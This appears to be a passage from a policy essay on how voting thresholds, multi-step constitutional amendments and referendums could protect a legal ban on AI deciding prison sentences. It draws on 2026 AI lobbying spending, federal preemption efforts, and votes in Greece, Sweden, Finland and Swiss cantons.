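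The multiple also applies to citizens who want to add a ban. They are the side that wants change, so they must spend first and the company can respond. If the company would spend $10 million to stop them, they need $20 million under a simple majority rule and about $29 million under a two-thirds rule. Requiring two-thirds both to add and to remove bans therefore protects whatever the law is on the day the rule takes effect. That would help defenders of human judges in Virginia, where the law already reserves sentencing for humans, but it would help the company in a state with no such law.

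The order of moves also matters. If the civil-liberties group had to commit its money first and the company could then respond, keeping the ban would cost the group about 1.5 times the company's limit under a two-thirds rule, and nearly 2 times under a simple majority. The higher threshold still helps the group, but the group would now need a bigger budget than the company. This case is more worrying because a company with money in reserve can often wait to see what its opponents do.

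### Promises that cost almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) presents another model, in which an outsider can control a committee's decision at no cost if they can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Thresholds may therefore not raise the price of lobbying at all.

Suppose each of 100 members would give up $50,000 to keep the ban on AI sentencing. The company promises every member $60,000 for a vote to lift the ban if that vote is decisive, and $10 if it isn't. If a member's vote is decisive, the $60,000 more than makes up for losing the ban. If it isn't, the result will be the same however they vote, so they may as well take the $10. All 100 members therefore vote to lift the ban. Since no single vote was decisive, the company pays each member $10, or $1,000 in total, for a result that every member opposed.

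The threshold hardly matters if the company promises to pay only for decisive votes. When all 100 voters are in favour, no single vote is decisive whether the change needs 51, 67 or 99 votes, so the company owes nothing. If the change needs all 100 votes, every vote is decisive and the company owes $6 million.

The trick becomes expensive if members care about how they vote as well as about the result. A member who expects any vote for AI sentencing to anger constituents will want compensation for it, even if that vote isn't decisive. The company must then pay at least one more member than the threshold requires, so that nobody is decisive. That means paying 52 members under simple majority and 68 under a two-thirds rule. The higher threshold is therefore useful again when voters notice how their representatives vote. Secret voting is another defence, because the company can't reward votes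 it can't see. But constituents couldn't see them either, which seems a serious drawback in an elected legislature.

A contract like this would be a crime in most democracies and hard to enforce, but a large campaign fund can legally have a similar effect. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the approach that cryptocurrency companies pioneered in 2024 through a super PAC, a US committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The companies build up a huge fund, punish candidates who favour rules they dislike, and give money to allies in both parties. If legislators believe the threat, the companies can leave much of the fund unspent.

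The models also leave out party leaders, who tell members how to vote, and committee chairs, who can often stop a bill before anyone votes on it, in which case the company needs to persuade only the chair. They omit the useful information that some lobbyists supply. They also include only one company and one opponent, whereas AI developers disagree with each other about regulation and spend money on both sides.

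### What AI developers spend

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Federal filings show that it received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, another AI developer. Sledge notes that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on the condition that none of it goes to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

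Anthropic, an AI developer, partly funds the defence of AI regulation. In the vote-buying model, this raises the price of deregulation, which helps anyone who wants a reserved list. But Anthropic also has commercial interests, and it might not fund the defence of a ban that kept its models out of the courts.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the nomination still went to a critic of the industry.

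After that, both networks became cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. The largest amount spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. In Montana, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $590,000 on a House candidate who also lost. In Florida, Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on a challenger who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

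The networks' overall records look better than this because much of the money went to candidates who were already likely to win. White (2026) describes this tactic in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and in 10 of the 18 competitive races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency money together and reports that the side the industries supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

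Money for candidates in safe seats may not change who wins, but it can still be useful to the donor because the winner knows who paid. The money also goes to both parties. A company that expects to need 67 votes has good reason to spread it this way, since neither party could meet a two-thirds rule alone. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $18.5 million from pro-AI groups for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats, leaving out nonprofits that don't have to name their donors.

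Direct lobbying costs less than elections. Companies that lobby the US federal government must report what they spend, and OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up what the digital industry declared spending on lobbying in Brussels and found a total of €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023. That total includes many companies whose main business isn't AI.

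### The campaign to override state laws

A company that loses in a state legislature can try to get Congress to override the state's law, which lawyers call preemption. A valid federal statute overrides state constitutions as well as ordinary state laws. If Virginia put its rule on human sentencing into its constitution and required two-thirds of the legislature to change it, Congress could still override the rule without any vote in Virginia, at least where the US Constitution lets Congress regulate the matter. An amendment rule therefore gives less protection when a higher level of government can override it.

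In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they could pass a budget bill without any Democrats but would have needed seven to pass an ordinary bill.

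At least one member of the House, the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she hadn't known the AI provision was in the bill when she voted for it. Testa's *Bicameralism* associates this risk with having two chambers, since pressure groups can get favourable provisions through when the chambers don't have time to consider a bill's consequences. The risk also limits how far one can trust adding up the multiples, which assumes that opponents know there is something to fight.

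The Senate did notice the provision, and on 1 July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, since senators who had supported the provision, including its main champion, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once they saw that it would lose. Still, the companies and their allies had needed only a simple majority and could not hold one.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were looking for another bill to carry the override in November 2025. When that failed too, the White House bypassed Congress with an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally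 burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, invited comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes all these steps. It also reports the objection of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. EPIC may well be right, but a threat can sway a legislature before any court has tested it. Colorado was facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department when its legislature replaced the AI Act with a weaker law based mainly on notices. The governor signed it in May 2026, before a court had ruled on either suit. EPIC said the new law drops many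 important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits are a plausible cause of the change, though businesses in Colorado had been complaining about the original law since it passed.

Congress has moved towards a narrower override. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill based on part of a broader proposal, followed in July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their rules for those who deploy or use AI. Virginia's sentencing law should therefore survive, because it governs how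 courts use a system rather than how developers build it.

By November Trahan wanted to go further and make the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. Her party takes control of the House in January 2027. But as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, any bill Congress passes must still get past a president who prefers light regulation. At the end of November 2026, no federal statute broadly overrode state AI laws.

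The vote-buying arithmetic may explain why this has been hard. Backers of a federal override would have to spend about 2 times what opponents would spend to win the House, 2.4 times to win the Senate if it needs 60 votes, and the same amount to win the president, for a total of about 5.4 times. This ignores Congress's power to override a veto. The president was on the companies' side, which lowers the figure. But unpopularity explains the failures at least as well. Rouhandeh cites a CNN poll from September 2026 in which more than 75 per cent of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI.

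### Does the money change votes?

None of this spending proves influence. Groups give to legislators who already agree with them, so a link between donations and votes may only reflect that agreement.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) go further and argue that campaign contributions mostly don't buy policy. Gordon Tullock, who co-wrote *The Calculus of Consent*, had asked thirty years earlier why there was so little money in US politics if it could buy something as valuable as policy. Their answer is that people give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might support a football club. On that view, $79 million from AI donors is better evidence of the donors' enthusiasm than of future laws.

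Dal Bó's model gives the opposite explanation, that there is little money in politics because influence is cheap. A company that can get its way with promises has no need to spend more. Both explanations predict small sums, so total spending can't show which is right.

Experiments, both deliberate and natural, give better evidence of how money affects politics. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a US campaign group that was asking 191 congressional offices to meet its supporters, all of whom had donated to campaigns. They told a randomly chosen set of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Senior staff and members of Congress were available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. Because the offices were assigned at random, the difference can't come from donors choosing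 friendly offices.

In another study, the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24 per cent. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients had apparently been paying for their connection to the senator.

Both studies are about access, and neither shows that a legislator changed a vote. But access matters most when few other people are paying attention. AI companies lost the 99–1 vote and several expensive elections in full public view, and an open attempt to let AI send people to prison would probably fail too. A clause on page 400 of a budget bill that let AI set sentences of under 30 days for unpaid fines would have a better chance. If a legislature wants a two-thirds rule to protect its reserved list against that kind of lobbying,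 the rule has to cover exceptions and changes of definition as well as removals.

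## Does amending in several steps protect the list?

A voting threshold sets how many members must agree in a single vote. A multi-step amendment rule also requires them, or their successors, to agree again later, usually after an election. If a constitution with such a rule banned AI from sentencing people to prison, one parliament could vote to remove the ban, but human judges would keep doing the sentencing until the next parliament also voted to remove it.

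### Why an election between the votes might help

Before a removal takes effect, an election lets voters replace the members who voted for it. Opponents who missed the first vote get time to find one another, raise money and test the software. The company that sells the software has to hold its coalition together for years. As with a second chamber, it must win two votes, but it can't know who will cast the later one. If 30 of 100 members leave at the election, about 15 of the company's 51 supporters will probably be among them, and it will have to win over uncommitted newcomers to replace them.

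Each of these benefits can fail. Few people choose a party for its policy on sentencing software, so a government can defy public opinion on the ban and still win re-election because the economy is doing well. If the same party wins, its new members will mostly vote as the old ones did. The delay also favours a company with a permanent office in the capital over a volunteer campaign that may not last four years.

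Requiring a second vote after an election blocks good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a parliament would approve a mistaken removal one time in five and a sensible one seven times in ten. If two parliaments decided independently, both would approve the mistaken removal one time in 25 and the sensible one about half the time. If the later parliament copied the earlier one, the odds would stay at one in five and seven in ten. How much the second vote protects the list therefore depends on how much the election changes the parliament.

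### Sweden and Finland

To amend Sweden's constitution, its parliament, the Riksdag, must pass the same wording twice, with a general election in between. A simple majority is enough both times. The proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, so that voters can hear about it, although five-sixths of the constitution committee can waive this.

The procedure can be quick, and the election between the votes does little to stop an amendment that the large parties on both sides support. In April 2022 the Riksdag first approved an amendment that would make it possible to prosecute journalists and their sources for a new offence of foreign espionage. Journalists' organisations objected, and the September election replaced a Social Democratic government with a right-wing one, but the new Riksdag still passed the amendment in November.

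Amending in several steps also does little against a narrow majority that wins twice. In 2023 a Swedish parliamentary committee on protecting democracy and the courts proposed requiring a two-thirds majority in the second vote.

Finland already amends its constitution in several steps. A simple majority of its parliament can leave an amendment pending until after the next election, when it needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. If five-sixths of those voting declare the amendment urgent, the same parliament can pass it by two-thirds without waiting for an election. With all 200 members voting, 34 could block the urgent declaration and 67 could defeat the amendment in the final vote.

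A parliament can use the fast route to weaken a protection as easily as to add one. In 2018 the Finnish parliament used it to loosen the constitutional secrecy of private communications so that it could give the intelligence services new powers. A government that wanted AI to clear a backlog of criminal cases could likewise call its amendment urgent. The five-sixths requirement protects the ban only if more than a sixth of those voting oppose treating the amendment as urgent.

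### Greece's Article 5B

Greece is halfway through a multi-step amendment on AI. In May 2026 the prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, outlined dozens of constitutional changes, including a proposed Article 5B under which "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", with its risks reduced and its advantages realised. His party's lead lawmaker on the revision called the changes a long-term guardrail, according to The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI*.

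The procedure, as Protothema's *Step by Step* sets it out, works like this:

1. At least 50 of the 300 members propose which articles to revise.
2. Parliament votes on each article twice, at least a month apart. An article that gets fewer than 151 votes either time drops out.
3. After an election, the new parliament decides the wording. It needs only 151 votes if the article got at least 180 in both earlier votes, and 180 if it did not.

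| | Votes before the election | Votes after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| Finland, normal route | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
| Finland, fast route | Five-sixths for urgency, two-thirds to pass | None |
| Greece, broad support early | At least 180 of 300, twice | 151 of 300 |
| Greece, narrow support early | At least 151 of 300, twice | 180 of 300 |

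Greece requires a three-fifths majority, or 180 votes, in only one of the two parliaments that vote on an amendment. The parliament before the election chooses which articles to amend, and the one after it writes the new text. An opposition party that helps an article reach 180 votes before the election may therefore give its rivals the power to write the new text alone.

That happened in 2019. In March, 224 members agreed to revise the article on electing the country's president, according to Protothema's *Greek House passes reform decoupling election of President*. The left-wing party Syriza then lost the election to Mitsotakis's New Democracy. Protothema's *Constitutional revisions approved* (2019) reports that New Democracy passed several of its revisions with its own 158 votes, and that Syriza opposed the new rules on the presidency. Another change, on appointments to independent authorities,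 passed by 158 to 139, according to The Greek Herald's *9 amendments to Greece’s constitution approved*.

In the debate of July 2026, the finance minister, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, compared AI to the race to the moon and to the nuclear arms race. He conceded that the drafters of a constitution cannot foresee the technology of 2040 or 2050, but argued that they can rank a country's values and put people above technology. The Communist member who spoke next, Nikos Karathanasopoulos, attacked the whole revision as a service to capital. He objected that the government side was using AI's effect on jobs to argue for pensions based on investment funds. The Hellenic Parliament's official minutes, *Πρακτικά Βουλής* (2026), include both speeches.

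Syriza's spokesman had complained three days earlier that the government was not seeking the consensus a revision needs (Amanatidis, 2026, *Τοποθέτηση Αμανατίδη Γιάννη*). The commentator Pallikaris (2026) wrote in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that parliament had rushed the AI article through almost unnoticed. If so, the country used little of the time the procedure is meant to allow for discussion.

On 27 July, 161 members voted for Article 5B, 94 voted against and 39 answered "present". On 16 September the figures were 161, 95 and 37, according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). No article in the revision reached 180. News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026) attributed the July result to the opposition's refusal to give any consent in the current parliament.

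Article 5B was 19 votes short, and those who answered "present" could have supplied them. According to Skai.gr, answering "present" means declining to take a position for now, which leaves room for agreement later. Another opposition party, PASOK, proposed constitutional guarantees of transparency, accountability and human oversight for AI, according to Euro2day's *Androulakis*. Answering "present" also makes tactical sense for a party that wants stronger wording, because it has more influence if the next government needs 180 votes for the text than if it needs 151.

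The next parliament will therefore need 180 votes to adopt Article 5B. Mitsotakis plans to hold the election in spring 2027, before Greece takes over the EU Council presidency in July (Carassava, 2026, *Mitsotakis Rules Out Snap Election, Eyes Spring 2027 Vote*). On 1 December the likely dates were still under discussion, according to Ethnos' *Οι επικρατέστερες ημερομηνίες για κάλπες, τα εκλογικά σενάρια που κλείνει η κυβέρνηση* (2026).

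Under the constitution, the next parliament decides on the revision in its first session. Some constitutional scholars think the whole revision lapses if nobody can form a government and that parliament is dissolved at once. The government disagrees, citing a Supreme Court ruling that such a "one-day parliament" does not count as a session. That ruling concerned the time limit for prosecuting a former minister, so it may not settle the matter.

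Even if Article 5B passes as proposed, it will reserve no decision for humans, because it doesn't specify who must make AI serve freedom or what AI may not do. Someone who wanted AI to impose prison sentences could cite the article and argue that consistent sentences serve freedom better than ones that vary with a judge's mood or fatigue. Article 8 of the present constitution comes closer to reserving a decision for humans. It forbids depriving people of the judge whom the law assigns to them (Constitute Project's *Greece's Constitution of 1975 with Amendments through 2019*). A court would presumably take "judge" to mean a person, but nobody had software in mind when they wrote the article.

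Because the next parliament decides the wording, it could in principle still add a ban on AI prison sentences to Article 5B if 180 members agreed. *Provisional Report Greece* (2026), by a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE), suggested that requiring a qualified majority could encourage the Greek parties to compromise, but it was discussing the appointment and removal of judges. On AI, the 180-vote requirement has so far delayed a compromise.

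### Do harder procedures mean fewer amendments?

Political scientists disagree about how much the formal difficulty of amending a constitution affects how often it changes. In the best-known early study, published in 1994, Donald Lutz counted the amendments per year to the constitutions of the 50 US states and about thirty countries. He used the states' experience to score how much each hurdle in a procedure slowed amendment, then added up the scores to measure the procedure's difficulty. Constitutions with harder procedures were amended less often, and longer constitutions more often, perhaps because they contain more details that go out of date. A reserved list that named every forbidden use would probably have the same problem.

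The title of a 2015 article by Tom Ginsburg and James Melton asks whether the constitutional amendment rule matters at all. Using data on national constitutions since 1789, they showed that existing measures of amendment difficulty agreed poorly with one another. They argued that countries also differ in "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is normal. They measured this by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which was a better predictor of how often it amended its current one than the formal procedure was.

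Their measure is ingenious but hard to interpret, because a country's previous constitution may have had a similar amendment rule, used by the same parties. Some of what they call culture could therefore be a lasting effect of that earlier rule.

George Tsebelis replied in 2022 with data from more than ninety democracies. He built an index of how rigid each constitution is, based on which people or bodies must agree to an amendment (the "veto players") and what majorities they need to approve it. The more agreement a constitution requires, the fewer changes can satisfy everyone. He found that countries with rigid constitutions make few significant amendments, while countries with flexible ones vary widely, because politicians who can easily amend a constitution may not want to. This explains why a study that looks only at averages can find a weak relationship between rigidity and the number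 of amendments.

Tsebelis seems to have the stronger argument, at least for very demanding procedures. But studies of this kind count only formal amendments, so they can't show that a hard procedure would keep AI out of sentencing. A legislature that could not amend the ban might pass an ordinary law that renamed short prison terms "administrative detention", and the ban would still look stable in the data.

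### Different protection for different entries

Different parts of a reserved list can have different amendment rules. Some constitutions make certain provisions harder to change than others, which Rosalind Dixon and David Landau call "tiered constitutional design." They argue that tiers can protect the core of a democracy from a temporary majority while leaving the rest flexible. In South Africa, changing the constitution's founding values takes 75% of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. Changing the bill of rights takes two-thirds of the Assembly and six provinces, and most other changes take two-thirds of the Assembly alone.

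On a tiered reserved list, changing the entry for prison sentences might require the approval of two parliaments, while changing the one for parking fines might take only an ordinary law. Tiering fits the accountability argument, which is much stronger for prison than for a fine. Parliament could also update minor entries without a long procedure.

But someone has to decide which tier a change belongs to. Ecuador's constitution has an easy route for minor amendments and harder ones for changes to the basic structure of the state. In 2014 its Constitutional Court let the government use the easy route to abolish presidential term limits, and the legislature, which the president's party controlled, did so in 2015. An AI vendor could similarly argue that allowing "sentence recommendations that take effect unless a judge objects" belongs in the easier tier. Anyone who wanted to weaken the list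 would then have a reason to seek influence over the judges who classify proposals.

The top tier can be a clause that no majority can lawfully change. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any amendment that would affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Article 104 allows only a judge to decide on imprisonment, and a two-thirds vote in both chambers can normally amend it. But if the Federal Constitutional Court held that a prison sentence imposed by a machine violates human dignity, no amendment could permit one.

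The court has read the clause narrowly. In 1970 it upheld, over three dissents, an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without review by the ordinary courts. Unamendable clauses also give judges the final say on what principles such as dignity require, so they are hard to reconcile with Waldron's objection to binding later voters. They seem especially risky for a list based on forecasts about technology. If a forecast is wrong, the only lawful remedies are to persuade the court to reverse itself or to adopt a new constitution.

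### How governments get round the barriers

Governments with large majorities have found ways past all these barriers. In 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz and its ally won about 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats. The constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to prepare a new constitution, but only two-thirds to amend that requirement. The two parties repealed it and in 2011 passed a new constitution with their own votes.

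In El Salvador, a simple majority of one legislature could approve a constitutional amendment, and two-thirds of the next had to ratify it. In April 2024, days before its term ended, the outgoing legislature approved an amendment that would let a single legislature change the constitution by a three-quarters vote. Voters had elected the next legislature in February, so they had no chance to react at the polls. The new legislature, in which President Nayib Bukele's party held 54 of the 60 seats, ratified the change in January 2025. In July it abolished presidential term limits in one day, by 57 votes to 3.

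El Salvador followed its two-parliament rule in order to abolish it. Sweden's nine-month period would have prevented the trick with the dates, because a proposal must be submitted well before the election. It would not have prevented the abolition itself, since Bukele's party won both elections by a wide margin. A multi-step rule for the reserved list should therefore apply to changes in the rule itself and require a real election campaign between the votes. Even then, it would mainly protect the list from governments that might lose the election.

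### What delay costs

Waiting for an election can leave people exposed to a dangerous new use of AI. In Sweden, a proposal that arrives just over nine months before an election can become law in less than a year. One that misses the nine-month deadline by a month may have to wait more than four years, unless the committee waives the deadline. Greece also bars any revision for five years after the last one. If its next parliament completes the current revision in 2027 without banning AI from deciding prison sentences, Greeks could not add that ban to the constitution before 2032.

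Software companies don't have to wait for the second vote. Suppose courts begin to use an AI system to decide sentences of under a year while a ban is pending. By the second vote, the courts may have signed long contracts and stopped recruiting judges. Members who would have opposed the system at the start might then keep it because replacing it would cost too much.

An ordinary law avoids most of this delay. The Greek parliament could pass a statute banning AI from setting prison sentences, then use the slow procedure to decide whether to entrench the ban in the constitution. Delay is a serious obstacle to new bans only where they must go through the slow procedure, or where the government won't propose an ordinary law.

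Another solution is an emergency ban, which takes effect at once and lapses unless the legislature confirms it. US drug law works roughly this way, letting officials ban a new substance for two years, and extend the ban by one more, while they complete the normal procedure. The power exists because chemists can change a molecule faster than regulators can assess it. AI developers can also change a product quickly, so the comparison seems apt.

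But temporary bans tend to last. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration used this power against a whole class of substances related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban repeatedly before making it permanent in July 2025. In the Indian state of Bihar, governors reissued emergency laws each time they were due to lapse, and kept some in force for up to 14 years. India's Supreme Court condemned the practice in December 1986. Exceptions to a protection can last too. In July 2024 Finland's parliament used the five-sixths route to pass, by 167 votes to 31, a one-year law that let border guards turn away asylum seekers despite the constitution. In 2025 it extended the law to the end of 2026.

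Lapsing by default also creates an opportunity for lobbyists. A company can end the ban without a majority against it by keeping the confirmation vote off the agenda, perhaps with the help of one committee chair. The law that creates the emergency power could prevent this by fixing the date of the vote in advance. It could also forbid officials to reissue a lapsed ban without new evidence, so that they can't do what Bihar's governors did.

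How long the ban should last depends on what confirmation requires. If an ordinary vote is enough, a year would give the legislature time to hear evidence from courts, defendants and the vendor. If two parliaments must confirm the ban, one that expires before the election is almost useless, so it should run until the new parliament has had a few months to decide. For AI prison sentences, even a ban of several years would do little harm if no court used the technology yet. It would do more harm if thousands of people were in jail awaiting trial, the AI system could clear the backlog, and early tests showed that it sentenced fairly.

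## What do referendums add, and how have voters decided on AI?

A referendum lets people vote directly on a change to the reserved list, while an election held between two legislative votes gives them only an indirect say. Their power in a referendum depends on who can call it and who writes the text.

### Who controls the question?

A compulsory referendum is one that the constitution requires for every change of a certain kind, so nobody has to call it and the government can't avoid a vote it expects to lose. The Swiss canton of Geneva must put every change to its constitution to the voters, according to a ballot booklet from État de Genève (2024). But parliament usually still writes the text. If a canton's constitution banned AI prison sentences, parliament could not lift the ban on its own, but it could decide whether voters were offered a full repeal or an exception for short sentences.

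The canton of Basel-Landschaft also requires a referendum on any change in the law that gets less than four-fifths of the votes in parliament. In 2025 members voted by 53 to 22 to cut benefits for people with low incomes but substantial savings, and 55% of voters then rejected the cut, according to the University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025). Under this rule a minority of members can send a change to the voters but cannot block it alone, which avoids part of Schwartzberg's complaint about supermajorities.

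A government that can call a referendum whenever it likes controls the timing and the wording. The British government chose to hold the 2016 vote on leaving the EU, and at first proposed a yes-or-no question. The independent Electoral Commission advised that this might favour "yes", which meant staying, so Parliament changed the answers to "remain" and "leave". A government that wanted automated courts could wait for a scandal about an erratic judge and then ask whether people wanted consistent sentencing.

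In a popular initiative, citizens write a proposal and force a vote on it by collecting signatures. Citizens, or any organisation that can afford to collect the signatures, can propose a ban that no party in parliament would support. In California, the legislature cannot repeal a statute that voters passed by initiative unless the voters agree or the initiative allows it. A ban on letting AI set prison sentences that passed this way would be harder to remove than an ordinary law, even if it were not part of the constitution.

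Officials can still influence how voters see an initiative. Before California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage, the state's attorney general changed the measure's official title from "Limit on Marriage" to one saying that it eliminated same-sex couples' right to marry. The measure's supporters sued over the change and lost.

In some places citizens can also force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed. In Zurich, 45 of the 180 members of parliament can force one too, according to easyvote's *Änderung Energiegesetz* (2025).

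A Californian vote of this kind was fairly close to the prison example. In 2018 the legislature passed a law to replace cash bail, the money that defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial, with a system based on statistical estimates of how risky it would be to release them. Bail companies organised a petition against the law, and 56.4% of voters rejected it in 2020. Some civil-rights groups had warned that the estimates would be biased. But the law would also have destroyed the bail industry, so it is unclear how many people were voting against algorithms.

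### Three Swiss votes on digital integrity

Swiss voters have decided on a broader idea called digital integrity, which Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party, came up with more than a decade ago. According to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*, Roussel wants the law to treat the misuse of someone's data as harm to a person, rather than as a wrong to the data's owner.

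Geneva voted first, in June 2023, on an article that its parliament had written. *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (Grand Conseil de Genève, 2022) protects people against abusive processing of their data and includes rights to digital security, to a life offline and to be forgotten, but no right to a human decision. In the ballot question, the canton described the amendment as being for "strong protection of the individual in the digital space" (État de Genève, 2023). About 94% voted yes, perhaps partly because the question mentioned a benefit and no drawback.

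Neuchâtel voted on a similar amendment, also proposed by its parliament, on 24 November 2024. État de Neuchâtel's plain-language leaflet for voters, *Votation cantonale 24.11.2024* (2024), described the aim as protecting the personal data the canton uses. The amendment won 91.5% of the vote on a turnout of 28.7%, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024). The EDU, a small Christian conservative party, was the only party to campaign for a no vote. The party supported more protection online but objected to ranking digital integrity alongside physical and mental integrity.

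In Zurich the Pirate Party wrote the initiative itself and collected more than 9,800 valid signatures, when it needed 6,000. The initiative listed six rights, including a right not to be judged by a machine. The cantonal government (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich) interpreted this right in *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2024) to mean that an algorithm must not decide alone on anything that affects a person's fundamental rights. Zurich's criminal courts are cantonal, so the right might have covered prison sentences. But federal law governs criminal procedure and would prevail in a conflict.

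The cantonal parliament debated the initiative on 12 May 2025. According to the minutes, Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025), most of the criticism concerned other rights on the list. Jacqueline Fehr, the minister responsible, argued that an absolute right to be forgotten would have required the state to destroy its files on the people whom Swiss authorities once forced into institutions, which would have prevented research into them. A right to a life offline might require universities to offer enrolment, teaching and exams without the internet. Speakers for the right-wing SVP and the liberal FDP said that the initiative would be expensive and raised false hopes, since a canton cannot regulate how private companies use data.

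The right not to be judged by a machine met much less resistance. Nicola Yuste, a Social Democrat, said that nobody wanted an incomprehensible algorithm to make decisions about their life by itself, and that as far as she knew this wasn't happening in Zurich. The government replied mainly that it was already setting up a public register of the algorithms its offices use. A defendant could learn from such a register that a machine had passed sentence, but the register wouldn't prevent it.

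Parliament rejected the initiative by 170 votes to 5 and adopted a milder counter-proposal by 100 to 75. Under the counter-proposal, a human would "as a rule" make decisions that restrict fundamental rights, and an algorithm would not make them alone. This would cover imprisonment, but "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions. Both texts were general proposals, so parliament would have written the final constitutional wording after the vote. The government opposed both texts, and voters rejected them on 30 November 2025. Turnout was about 46%, with 74.6% voting against the initiative and 55.6% against the counter-proposal.

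Several members of parliament had expected otherwise because of the results in Geneva and Neuchâtel. Benjamin Krähenmann, a Green, told opponents they would suffer a crushing defeat, and Tina Deplazes of the Centre party was sure a majority in Zurich would support the cause.

Voters had to accept or reject all six rights together, so the result doesn't show that people in Zurich are content to be judged by machines either. Suppose that 80% of voters supported each right, that their opinions on the six were independent, and that anyone who didn't support all six voted no. The yes share would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%, close to the 25.4% that the initiative got. The match is a coincidence, and real opinions would not be independent, but the example shows how a package of popular rights can lose by three to one.

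The counter-proposal did 19 percentage points better than the initiative, but it also had parliament's backing and differed in almost every clause, so its milder wording on human decisions may have had little to do with the result. A survey of voters' motives would help, but gfs.bern (2026) surveys about 3,000 people on their reasons after every Swiss federal vote, and Zurich's vote was cantonal. The Geneva and Neuchâtel votes are even weaker evidence about reserved decisions, because their texts contained none. A vote on one sentence, such as "No AI system may sentence a person to prison", would be much better evidence than all three.

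### California's proposed amendment

A Californian proposal is much narrower. In December 2026 Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, announced a constitutional amendment to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). But a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decisions in its creation. The amendment covers only lawmaking, so it would leave the rules on sentencing as they are.

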